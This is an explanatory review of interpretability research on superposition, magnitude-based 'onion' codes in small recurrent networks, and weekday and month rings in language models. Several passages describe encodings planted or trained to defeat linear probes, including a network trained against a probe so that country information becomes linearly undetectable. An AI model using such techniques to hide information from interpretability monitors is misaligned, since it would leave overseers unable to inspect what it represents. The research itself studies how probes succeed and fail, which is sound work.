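Constructive interference also works with smaller weights. A network that stores features separately and filters out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so its squared weights sum to about the number of features. The best linear solution is a projection onto the m directions in which the data vary most, and its squared weights sum to exactly m. For the twelve months, the sum is about 12 for six antipodal pairs and 2 for a circle in two dimensions. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it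 favours linear superposition. A tight bottleneck also favours it, because there are too few dimensions to keep the features apart, and a few shared directions capture much of what correlated features have in common.

To test this on real text, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had similar directions and formed clusters. With 800 dimensions, the clusters faded but reappeared when training included weight decay. The months formed a circle here too, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

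Linear recovery in this setting does not always mean that the layer stores the word itself. When "Beatles" was the only active word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. On ordinary text the network reached an R² above 0.5 for "Beatles", because the band members' surnames and other related words raised the output for it. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test inputs that contained "Beatles". A linear probe for the word might therefore succeed largely by detecting the words that usually appear with it.

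In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition, all of them among the most frequent, and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition. They used an R² cutoff of 0.5, so the 4,073 are words whose values a weighted sum does not reproduce well. A linear probe may still detect some of them. For example, a linear decoder scores an R² of exactly 0.5 on an antipodal pair of independent features, yet a linear probe with a threshold reads rare features in such a pair almost perfectly. The count therefore does not establish that nonlinear storage is the rule when dimensions are scarce. AUC scores for the same words would show how many a linear probe fails to detect.

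The encoder in all these experiments is also linear, so the network stores every word by adding up directions, even the words in nonlinear superposition. The paper calls the setting intentionally simple and leaves untied autoencoders, whose reading directions can differ from their writing directions, for later work. In this simple setting, a shortage of dimensions led networks to overlap their directions and exploit correlations in the data.

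### Why a shortage does not explain the puzzle

One entrant found food and country on one axis in BlueDot's network, even though the layer has 64 dimensions for eight features, enough to give each feature its own axis. The entrant called the shared axis a vivid example of superposition, but that term describes a network that starts to use one axis for two features because it has run out of free directions.

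Eight linear readouts can separate every combination of eight yes-or-no features unless the layer has fewer than eight dimensions. Each readout with a threshold makes one flat cut through activation space, and each combination needs its own region. By a standard result in geometry, n cuts in m dimensions produce at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m) regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Two cuts on a line produce three regions, so no linear encoding on a single axis can separate all four combinations of two features. Eight features have 256 combinations, and eight cuts produce at most 247 regions in six dimensions, 255 in seven and 256 in eight.

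The puzzle layer has 11 working neurons and 53 that are almost always off. Those 53 are evidence that the layer was not short of dimensions, because training on the task would otherwise have tended to bring some of them back into use.

The encoding also doesn't look like the ones that a shortage of dimensions produced in the toy networks. Food and country are each present in about half the sentences and are nearly independent, so both occur in about a quarter of them. An antipodal pair would miss both features in those sentences, so its answers on each feature would be only about 75% accurate, compared with more than 95% for BlueDot's network. The two features also lack the strong correlation that would make constructive interference useful. Under superposition, every feature has a direction, but country, as encoded on the food axis, does not.

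A magnitude code separates all four combinations of two features on one axis, so it would save a meaningful amount of space in a layer with only, say, four dimensions. A shortage of dimensions could therefore be a good explanation for the same code in a much narrower network. One could test this by training BlueDot's architecture on the task alone, with the third layer narrowed to eight, six and four neurons, and fitting a linear probe for country each time.

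Another network by the same entrant suggests a different explanation for the puzzle. For the last task, the entrant reserved two dimensions for country and trained a linear probe alongside the network, with a loss that pushed the network to make the probe fail. Sentences that mention a country ended up in two clumps with a band of other sentences between them. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.52 and a nonlinear one 0.97. The entrant had not prescribed this shape, and country had twice as many dimensions as a linear encoding needs, so the nonlinear encoding came from the training against the linear probe and not from a shortage of dimensions.

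## Onion codes in small recurrent networks

The autoencoders in these experiments had only one step to decode their features, which is too few for a magnitude code. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores the information it will use later in a single activation, the hidden state, which it updates after every token. It can then decode that state over several steps as it produces output.

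Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to memorise and repeat short sequences. In the smallest networks, a token's place in the sequence determined the size of its vector in the hidden state rather than the vector's direction. This is the clearest known case of unaided training producing a nonlinear encoding.

### The network and the task

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs). At step t, a GRU takes in a token's vector x_t and turns the old hidden state h_{t−1} into a new one:

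z_t = σ(W_z·x_t + U_z·h_{t−1} + b_z)

r_t = σ(W_r·x_t + U_r·h_{t−1} + b_r)

u_t = tanh(W_h·x_t + U_h·(r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + b_h)

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here σ maps each entry to between 0 and 1, tanh maps each entry to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector u_t is the new content, and r_t controls how much the old state contributes to it. The update gate z_t controls how much of the old state the new content replaces, from all of it where an entry of z_t is 1 to none of it where the entry is 0 and the gate is closed. A linear readout of the hidden state then scores each symbol as the next output.

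Each sequence had between one and nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols. A special token marked the end, after which the network had to output the same tokens in the same order. At each output step, it received its own previous output as input. This feedback, called autoregressive decoding, matters a great deal. The hidden state at the end of the sequence is the only link between the input sequence and the output, so it has to hold every token and its position.

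Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six widths (the number of entries in the hidden state), using weight decay and a loss that measured only output errors. Networks with 128 or more entries repeated essentially every test sequence without a mistake. Those with 64 entries got 97% of sequences entirely right, and those with 48 got 95%.

### Three hypotheses about the hidden state

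The researchers first expected each position to have its own linear subspace. To test this, they searched for a rotation of the hidden state after which every coordinate belonged to at most one position. They then ran a network on two sequences, copied the coordinates for some positions from one hidden state into the other, and generated the output from the edited state. For example, copying the first position of "B C" into "A D" should make the network output "B D".

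The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs are convenient when a network receives its own output, because after producing A it can find the stored pair that begins with A and output the other token. If A occurs twice, the network needs some further mechanism. The test was similar, except that replacing one token meant replacing both pairs that contain it.

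The third hypothesis was the onion code. The researchers learned one vector e for each symbol and a set of scales s_j for each position j. To replace symbol p with symbol q at position j, they added s_j ⊙ (e_q − e_p) to the hidden state. Each entry of s_j combined an exponential function of j with a linear one.

The table gives the share of interventions that produced the intended output:

| Width | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
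|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Token-pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Both linear interventions always work at width 1,024 but almost never at width 64. The onion intervention works on 87% of attempts at width 64, but on only 21% without the exponential term. The onion intervention can do little of the network's computation itself, because the vector it adds doesn't depend on any other token in the sequence.

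The onion intervention also succeeds on the large networks, even though these have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest this is because the scales can differ from entry to entry. Scales that are large in some entries and small in others roughly imitate separate subspaces. A high onion score alone therefore doesn't identify an onion code. The evidence for one at width 64 is the high onion score together with the failure of both linear interventions.

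### How closing gates set the scales

The researchers arrived at the third hypothesis by looking at the update gates. In a network of width 1,024, each gate closed sharply, and different gates closed at different positions. An entry whose gate closes just after the third token keeps that token's content, so entries whose gates close at the same position form a subspace for that position. In a network of width 64, all the gates closed gradually and at the same time.

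The last GRU equation explains why gradual closing produces different scales. Suppose for simplicity that u_t depends only on the current token. That token enters with weight z_t, and every later update multiplies it by one minus the gate. After L tokens, its weight is

c_t = z_t·(1 − z_{t+1})·…·(1 − z_L).

If the gate stays at one half, three tokens get weights of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the latest token has the largest weight. To repeat a sequence in its original order, the network needs the earliest token to have the largest weight, so the gate must close fast enough to reverse the order of the weights. Gates of 1, 1/11 and 1/111 give weights of 100/111, 10/111 and 1/111, each a tenth of the one before.

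### Peeling off three tokens by hand

Take three symbols with the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), and store the sequence B, A, C at scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The state is

(0, 1) + 0.1·(1, 0) + 0.01·(−1, −1) = (0.09, 0.99).

To decode it, multiply the state entry by entry with each symbol's vector, add up the products, and output the symbol with the highest score. Then subtract that symbol's vector at the scale for its position and repeat:

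| Position | Remaining state | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.09, 0.99) | 0.09 | 0.99 | −1.08 | B |
| 2 | (0.09, −0.01) | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.08 | A |
| 3 | (−0.01, −0.01) | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | C |

The subtraction requires feedback because the network must receive the token it has just output before it can remove that token from the state. The subtraction also works when tokens repeat. The sequence B, B, A gives (0.01, 1.1), and removing B once leaves (0.01, 0.1), where B's entry is still the larger.

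Csordás and colleagues built a simplified recurrent model that works this way, with each scale 0.4 times the one before. Because this factor is below one half, the scales of all later tokens add up to less than the current token's scale. They trained only the symbol vectors and the output layer, and all five runs reached perfect accuracy. The scales were fixed before training, so the model's onion code is a planted encoding. The model confirms that the scheme works, but the evidence that gradient descent can find it comes from the GRUs.

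An onion code stores tokens by addition, as superposition does. But its vectors for one symbol at different positions are parallel or nearly parallel, so no weighted sum can separate them by direction. The code also violates the second half of Olah's definition of linearity, which requires that scaling a feature make it more intense. In the example, making a token's vector ten times larger would move the token to an earlier position.

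### What probes can read

Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final hidden state. At width 64, two probes that output all the tokens at once did poorly: a linear probe was 1% accurate and a small feedforward network 4%. A recurrent probe that decoded one token per step without receiving its own outputs reached 25%. The same kind of probe reached 98% when it did receive them. An onion probe, which subtracts each decoded token at a learned scale, reached 97%. At width 1,024, even the linear probe was 99% accurate.

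The paper's conclusion that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion code is too strong as a general claim, because a feedforward network with enough layers could do each subtraction in turn. But the ordinary nonlinear probe did fail here on information that the network used successfully. The usual test for nonlinear encodings, which compares a linear probe with a small nonlinear one, would have found none in these networks.

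The linear probe's 1% score appears to count a sequence as correct only if every token is correct, so a probe can score poorly while still detecting individual tokens fairly well. In the example with three symbols, if all 27 sequences are equally likely, a probe for C with weight vector (−1, −1) detects C with an AUC of 1 in the first position, 0.78 in the second and 0.65 in the third. A C in a later position also raises the probe's output, but an earlier token can easily outweigh it.

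With 30 symbols, an earlier C is less likely to interfere with the probe. If the symbols' vectors are linearly independent, each scale is less than half the one before, and there is no noise, a suitable linear probe for one symbol has an AUC of 0.88 at the fifth position and 0.79 at the ninth. Probes on real networks may do worse because later tokens are stored at such small scales. Csordás and colleagues scored their probes by accuracy, so we don't know how much a linear probe could detect at each position in the trained GRUs.

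### Networks without feedback

A shortage of space seems an obvious explanation for the onion code. Csordás and colleagues point out that separate encodings for 30 symbols at each of nine positions require a network to distinguish 270 directions (they round this to 300), whereas an onion code needs only 30. But they also trained GRUs that received a blank padding token at every output step instead of their own previous output. The results at width 64 were very different:

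| Measure at width 64 | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated exactly | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Token-pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Onion intervention | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Feedforward nonlinear probe | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Without feedback, networks of the same size stored the sequence in linear subspaces, mostly as pairs, and repeated it slightly more accurately. So 64 dimensions are enough for a linear code. That is about seven per position, and two are enough to place 30 symbols around a circle so that a linear readout can pick out each one. The search for subspaces also worked on networks this small, so its failure on the networks with feedback is stronger evidence that they don't store the sequence this way.

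Feedback alone does not produce an onion code either, since the networks of width 512 and 1,024 had feedback and used separate subspaces. The onion code appeared when dimensions were scarce and the network also had an easy way to peel it. Feedback makes peeling easy because the token to subtract arrives as the next input.

Gradient descent produced the onion code at width 64, which is a little surprising because a linear code of that size can reach perfect accuracy. This may be because a linear code is harder to use with feedback. Without feedback, padding tokens mark the output phase. With feedback, the same symbols arrive in both phases, so the network has to use part of its state to track the phase. The result shows that unaided training can produce a nonlinear encoding even when a linear one would fit.

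At width 48, feedback made a bigger difference to performance. The networks without it did not learn the task well, and neither linear intervention worked on more than 18% of attempts. With feedback, the networks repeated 95% of sequences exactly. An onion code can therefore also save space at this smaller width.

### The planted code as an onion with two layers

The four-level code in the BlueDot puzzle has a similar structure. Let a be 1 if a text mentions a food and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for a country. Write a XOR b for the quantity that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The level on the food axis is then

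x = −3 + 4a + 2(a XOR b).

This gives the same four levels as before, from −3 for texts with neither to 3 for texts with only a food. The code adds a coarse item with a step of 4 to a finer item with a step of 2, so one can decode it layer by layer, like peeling an onion. The sign of x gives a. Subtracting −3 + 4a leaves 0 or 2, which gives a XOR b, and combining that with a gives b. *Solving the BlueDot puzzle*, by the team that planted a ring for sentiment, also describes country as "a pure XOR with food".

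A plain onion code with the same two scales would store b itself as the finer item, giving x = −3 + 4a + 2b. Texts with a country would be at −1 and 3, and texts without one at −3 and 1. A linear probe for country would have an AUC of 0.75, because a country always raises x by 2. In the planted code, the effect of a country changes sign with food, so the AUC is only 0.5, no better than chance.

Nonlinear probes show the opposite pattern. The small nonlinear probe in *One axis and two features* read country almost perfectly, while a similar probe recovered only 4% of the sequences from the GRUs. The difference is largely due to depth. Along the food axis, the answer for country changes only twice, from no to yes and back. If a network stored nine yes-or-no items on one axis, each at half the scale of the one before, the axis would have 512 levels, and the answer for the last item would change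 511 times. A probe with one hidden layer needs roughly one ReLU neuron for each change, whereas a probe that peels off one item at a time needs only a few neurons per step.

A tool that finds the planted code may miss an onion code with many layers. For instance, a quadratic probe's score can change sign at most twice along any line.

### Whether larger models might use onion codes

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The code appeared only in small networks, and they studied only GRUs. An onion code is also a poor general memory, because to reach the fifth token the network must decode and remove the four before it. It suits sequences that the network reads back in a fixed order, forwards or backwards.

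Numerical precision also limits the number of layers. Csordás and colleagues found that networks could easily learn onion codes even in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. If scales shrink by a factor of 0.4 per token, the seventh token would have a scale of 0.004, too small to register reliably in a single entry between 1 and 2. The researchers suggest that many entries of the hidden state act together as an ensemble, which would recover some of the lost precision. They do not know how many tokens such a code could hold.

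They answer the objection about size by arguing that large language models are also short of room, because a relatively small residual stream has to hold an enormous number of features. This is reasonable, but superposition can also relieve the shortage, and their own networks without feedback were just as short of room and used linear subspaces. Language models do get feedback, since they receive their own output as input, but a transformer can attend to every earlier token, so it has much less need to pack a sequence into one activation.

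State-space models are a more likely place to find onion codes, because they compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size, as GRUs do. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, studied how Mamba, a well-known model of this kind, stores pairs of keys and values. After reading "A 6 B 3 C 7", for example, the model should answer 3 when it meets B again. In their simplified version, the state is a matrix M that adds up the products of value vectors and key vectors:

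M = Σ v_i·k_iᵀ, so that M·q = Σ v_i·(k_i·q).

For a query q, the dot product k_i·q is close to 1 for the matching key and close to 0 for the others, so M·q is approximately the right value. For each key, this is a linear readout of the state. When Koren and colleagues projected a trained model's state back onto the vocabulary, the stored pairs became visible. The required state size grows in proportion to the number of pairs but only logarithmically with the vocabulary size. Queries in this task can come in any order, which removes the main advantage of an onion code. The result fits the view that onion codes depend on a fixed order, but it doesn't test whether Mamba would learn one if the order were fixed.

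*Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) did use a fixed order, training small recurrent networks to output each input after a delay of k steps. In the networks with linear recurrence, which include a simple state-space model, each step multiplies the state by the same matrix. With two hidden dimensions and a linear readout, the trained matrix shrank and rotated the state, so old inputs spiralled towards zero and an input's age affected both its size and its direction. When a nonlinear network with two hidden dimensions had five inputs to remember, it dropped the less important ones as the delay grew, until only one was left. These networks never received their own outputs, and the analysis assumes that features are directions, so it does not test for onion codes either. A more direct test would be to train small state-space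 models on the repeat task, with and without feedback, and run the same interventions.

The one positive result for transformers comes from *Order by Scale*, which reports that a small attention-only transformer, trained in a controlled setting, can encode the order of items by their relative magnitudes in a weighted sum. For illustration, suppose "A then B" becomes 0.7·A + 0.3·B and "B then A" becomes 0.3·A + 0.7·B, with A and B perpendicular. The component along A is 0.7 if A comes first, 0.3 if it comes second and 0 if it is absent. One threshold can detect A in first place, but A in second place corresponds to the middle value, much as country does on the food axis. The paper cites onion codes as the precedent in recurrent networks and describes its own result as the first controlled demonstration of a relative code in attention-only transformers. Magnitude codes are therefore not limited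 to GRUs, though this evidence also comes from a small model.

Another test in a transformer had the opposite result. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested whether attention heads that write a token's position into the residual stream encode that position in the size of what they write. The correlation between size and position was weak, at most 0.31 in absolute value. The heads instead traced a smooth curve in two dimensions, which the paper describes as "coordinate coding along fixed axes, not magnitude coding".

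*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) comes closest to a search for such codes in large pretrained models. It modifies the sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. A standard sparse autoencoder chooses all the directions at once, while the modified version picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on the remainder, much as one peels an onion code. On four pretrained vision and vision-language models, it reconstructed activations more accurately than standard versions with the same number of directions.

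The paper calls this indirect evidence that its method finds features that linear encoders miss. But choosing directions one at a time can also help when features are ordinary directions that overlap, because removing one reduces its interference with the rest. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't show that these models use magnitude to distinguish features. Evidence for an onion code would require finding a direction that carries a different item at each scale, then changing one item without disturbing the others. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a large pretrained language model.

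## Circular features in language models

In several large language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a ring in calendar order, and so do those for the twelve months. These rings come from ordinary training on text, in models far larger than the recurrent networks that have onion codes. Researchers have not yet found an onion code in a large language model. The rings' implications for planted encodings depend on whether a linear readout can recover the information a ring stores.

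### Finding the rings

In 2022, Ziming Liu and other researchers reported the first circular features, in small networks trained only on modular addition. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others showed how such a network uses the circles to add. These networks had nothing else to learn, so it remained unclear whether a model trained on general text would form circles too.

Engels and colleagues searched for circular features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using the directions learned by sparse autoencoders. They expected an autoencoder to represent a ring with many similar directions, because training penalizes it for using several at once. So they grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the results in two-dimensional projections.

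They used two scores to measure how closely each slice matched their definition of an irreducible feature. For the first, they rotated the slice through 1,000 angles and estimated how much one coordinate reveals about the other. If the estimate is close to zero at even one angle, the slice probably holds two independent features. The second score is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band. A large share suggests a mixture of simpler features that do not occur together. A ring passes both tests because its two coordinates constrain each other at every rotation and no thin band contains most of its points.

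The GPT-2 groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the two scores combined. Mistral 7B had rings for days and months. Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and did not know whether the models have few such features or the method missed them.

### Using the rings

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the rings by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B, which also has both rings, got 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions right. Mistral 7B got 125 month and 31 weekday questions right. GPT-2 got 10 and 8, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a ring without being able to calculate with it.

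They then changed the starting day inside the model. They fitted two linear readouts to the activation at the day's token, which together give the day's position on the ring. They moved the activation to another day's position and set the rest of it to the average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that names the new day. In Mistral 7B, they also tried positions inside and outside the ring, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

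The ring of weekdays carries the starting day to later layers. Engels and colleagues made the stronger claim that such circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. That would be right if the model added two days to Monday by rotating Monday's position around the ring, but the intervention does not test how the model adds.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months and found that it uses ordinary addition. For "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, and later layers convert 14 to February. The researchers located a small subspace that holds the sum and copied its contents between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly.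 Copying from a month question into an addition prompt made the model output the sum, or oddly the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month.

The sums 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they would share a point on a ring of months. But the model represents them differently in layer 18, and copying these representations into an addition prompt produces different numbers. A ring for the answer appears reliably at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has combined its inputs.

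Layer 18 contains circles that represent numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle of period 10, 4, 14 and 24 share a position. Most of the addition is done by 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Each of these neurons takes two weighted sums of the activation, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the results, so the model uses linear readouts even for these circles.

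Llama-3.1-8B therefore uses the rings for days and months to represent its inputs and outputs, and does the calculation elsewhere. This is consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the input and saw the output change. But it casts doubt on their stronger claim, although they studied Mistral 7B and the earlier Llama 3 8B, which might work differently.

### Why months form a circle

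If models don't need a ring of months to calculate with months, something else must produce it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words appear near each other. They start with word embeddings, simple models that give each word a single vector. For words i and j, let P_ij be how often they occur close together, and P_i and P_j how often each occurs at all. Then

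M_ij ≈ ln[P_ij / (P_i·P_j)]

is positive if the words appear together more than chance would predict and negative if less. (The paper uses a close approximation to this logarithm that stays between −2 and 2.) Earlier work showed that methods such as word2vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers v for which Mv = λv, with λ its eigenvalue. Each leading eigenvector provides one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of the size of λ.

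Number the months m = 1 to 12, and suppose that M depends only on the interval between two months. January and February then have the same entry as November and December. Write C(d) for the entry at an interval of d months. Each row of the 12-by-12 matrix is the previous row shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. To see what its eigenvectors are, try a wave that completes k cycles a year, v_m = cos(30°·k·m). Multiplying by the matrix gives

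(Mv)_m = Σ_d C(d)·cos(30°·k·(m + d)) = cos(30°·k·m) · Σ_d C(d)·cos(30°·k·d),

where d runs over the twelve intervals from −5 to 6. Expanding the cosine also produces sine terms, but they cancel because an interval forwards counts the same as one backwards. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the last sum is its eigenvalue, λ_k. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so the two come as a pair.

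For illustration, let C(0) = 1 and let C halve with each further month, down to 1/64 at six months:

| Cycles per year, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue, λ_k | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The wave with k = 0 is constant and shifts all the months equally, so subtracting their average position removes it. The pair with k = 1 has the largest remaining eigenvalue. It places month m at an angle of 30°·m, which arranges the twelve months around a circle in calendar order. In this example, the circle accounts for 44% of the variance among the months. The next pair goes round twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle, a shape researchers have also seen in language models.

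The symmetry alone guarantees waves, but the slowest wave dominates only if months also co-occur less as they get further apart. If text mostly paired months half a year apart, a faster wave would dominate, and January and July could end up in the same place.

In English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the matrix entries for pairs of months do depend mainly on the interval between the months and fall off roughly exponentially as it grows. The months formed the predicted ring in embeddings of the 25,000 most common words. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the analysis on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The interval explained 87% of the variation in these entries, and the median angle from one month to the next was 31°, compared with a predicted 30°. The same explanation fits the month circle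 that Prieto and colleagues found in their autoencoder.

Karkada and colleagues found a similar ring of months in the language model Gemma 2 2B. When the prompt is only the month's name, "May" lies off the circle, presumably because it is also a common verb. When the prompt begins "The month of the year is", this distortion fades through the layers. The theory covers only word embeddings, not how a model uses context. Its match with Gemma suggests, but does not prove, that language models get their rings from the same statistics.

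Karkada and colleagues tested whether the rings come only from sentences that mention two months. They approximated deleting those sentences by setting every entry of M for a pair of months to zero, the value for unrelated words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order, though the researchers left "May" out when choosing the plane. The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse holds for "beach". The eigenvalues for the yearly wave grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. These tests used word embeddings, and nobody has retrained a language model without sentences that mention two months.

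This origin makes the ring a poor analogue for a magnitude code, because linear compression of text statistics is enough to produce a ring. Finding the leading eigenvectors of a matrix involves no neurons or nonlinear decoding, and the autoencoder without a ReLU also formed a month circle.

### Whether a circle defeats a linear probe

A linear probe can pick out any one of seven days equally spaced around a circle. Wednesday, for example, scores 1 along its own direction, while its neighbours score only 0.62. With n equally spaced values, the gap between the highest score and the next is 1 − cos(360°/n). This is 0.38 for days and 0.13 for months, but only 0.00015 for the 365 dates of a year. With a little noise, a linear probe restricted to the plane would be unable to pick out a single date. The faster waves reduce this problem because they separate neighbouring values more sharply.

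The faster waves also help a linear readout separate groups of days. There are 128 ways to sort seven days into "yes" and "no", but a straight line through the plane can produce only the 44 in which the "yes" days are consecutive. In the theory, seven days have three pairs of waves, which occupy six dimensions. If all three pairs are present, the seven points are in general position, and a linear readout exists for each of the 128 groupings. In practice, the fastest waves are the weakest, so noise may still make some of those readouts unreliable.

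Linear readouts can also recover a position along a curve. In the Wikipedia embeddings, historical years lie on an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues fitted linear probes that predict the year from the leading components, and the error shrank as they added components. Each component varies with the year roughly as a sine wave, and a weighted sum of enough sine waves can approximate a straight line.

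In the ring for weekdays, the angle encodes the day, and two linear readouts are enough to recover it. *Solving the BlueDot puzzle* plants a ring that looks much the same in a scatter plot but stores sentiment in the radius, which no weighted sum of the two coordinates recovers.

Circular features are good evidence that training on text produces features with more than one dimension. A researcher who looks only for single directions may find a separate direction for each day of the week and miss the order of the days. But circular features give no reason to expect that an ordinary language model encodes a feature in a way that linear probes can't detect, as BlueDot's network does with country.

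### A ring or seven spokes

Researchers also disagree about whether the weekday circle is a continuous curve or just seven points. If the positions between days are meaningful, the circle could represent a continuous quantity such as time, with Monday evening partway towards Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found signs of this in Mistral 7B, where phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday.

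Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, also treat the ring as continuous. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and another through the model's average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they used straight-line distances in activation space. As they moved an activation along the curve, the model's answer shifted smoothly from each day to the next. When they moved it in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

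In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the space between the days more directly. They used mostly neutral sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train," and the same model, with some checks on Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a curve through the weekday averages in layer 2 instead of layer 28. As they moved along this curve at constant speed, the model's output changed in steps, with little change near each day and most of it in between.

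They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28, for positions on, inside and outside the ring. Earlier work had found that models tend to be less sensitive to changes around activations they normally produce. Here, sensitivity was low in seven regions, one for each day of the week, which extended outwards from the centre like spokes.

Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive to changes along the ring at points between days as at the days themselves. Averaged over changes in all directions, Llama was only 1.12 times as sensitive between days, and GPT-2 XL showed almost no difference. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of the activations a model normally produces.

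The choice of layer probably explains why Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes. Close to the output, each day's score is nearly a weighted sum of the activation's components, so moving gradually from Wednesday's position to Thursday's gradually lowers Wednesday's score and raises Thursday's, even if the model never produces an activation between them. With the same weekday questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the response changed in steps when they moved the weekday token's activation at layer 2, but smoothly when they moved the answer's activation at layer 28. The correlation of 0.99 is also weak evidence about the gaps between days, since it compares distances between the seven averages.

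Their evidence about time of day is stronger. They collected activations for "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock times and all seven days. Changing the time moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the 24 hours of each day were spread across that day's share of the ring, the time should move the activation by up to about 26° in either direction. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large as those the clock times caused.

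Gupta and colleagues then had the model predict an hour after prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction that separates early from late times, with the component along the ring removed, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way it was moved. So the model stores time of day at the weekday token along a separate direction, not in the angle of the ring.

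Finally, the researchers checked whether ordinary text fills the arcs between days, using 32,799 web excerpts that each end in the name of a day. The raw activations were widely scattered, typically lying 0.65 ring radii from their day's average. To find the cause, they made seven versions of each excerpt that differed only in the final day. The earlier words mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. Subtracting the average of the seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and left seven clusters with little between them. The design favours this result because every excerpt ends by naming exactly one day. A harder test would use text about the night between Monday and Tuesday and read the activations at a token that names neither day.

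The results suggest that Llama, at least, represents weekdays as seven discrete states. Engels and colleagues' definition of an irreducible feature doesn't require continuity, so the weekday ring can still meet it. But a ring of seven states looks more like conventional superposition, in which seven features that rarely occur together could share a heptagon of overlapping directions, much as five features shared a pentagon in the toy autoencoder. The main difference is that the weekdays are in calendar order, a result of the statistics of text. Models might represent continuous quantities, such as colour, differently, but Gupta and colleagues leave those for later work.

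### What the radius carries

The radius sometimes varies with something meaningful in natural rings too. Engels and colleagues found that the rings in GPT-2 widen along a third axis, which they call intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. A linear readout along that axis recovers the intensity, even though the radius also reflects it.

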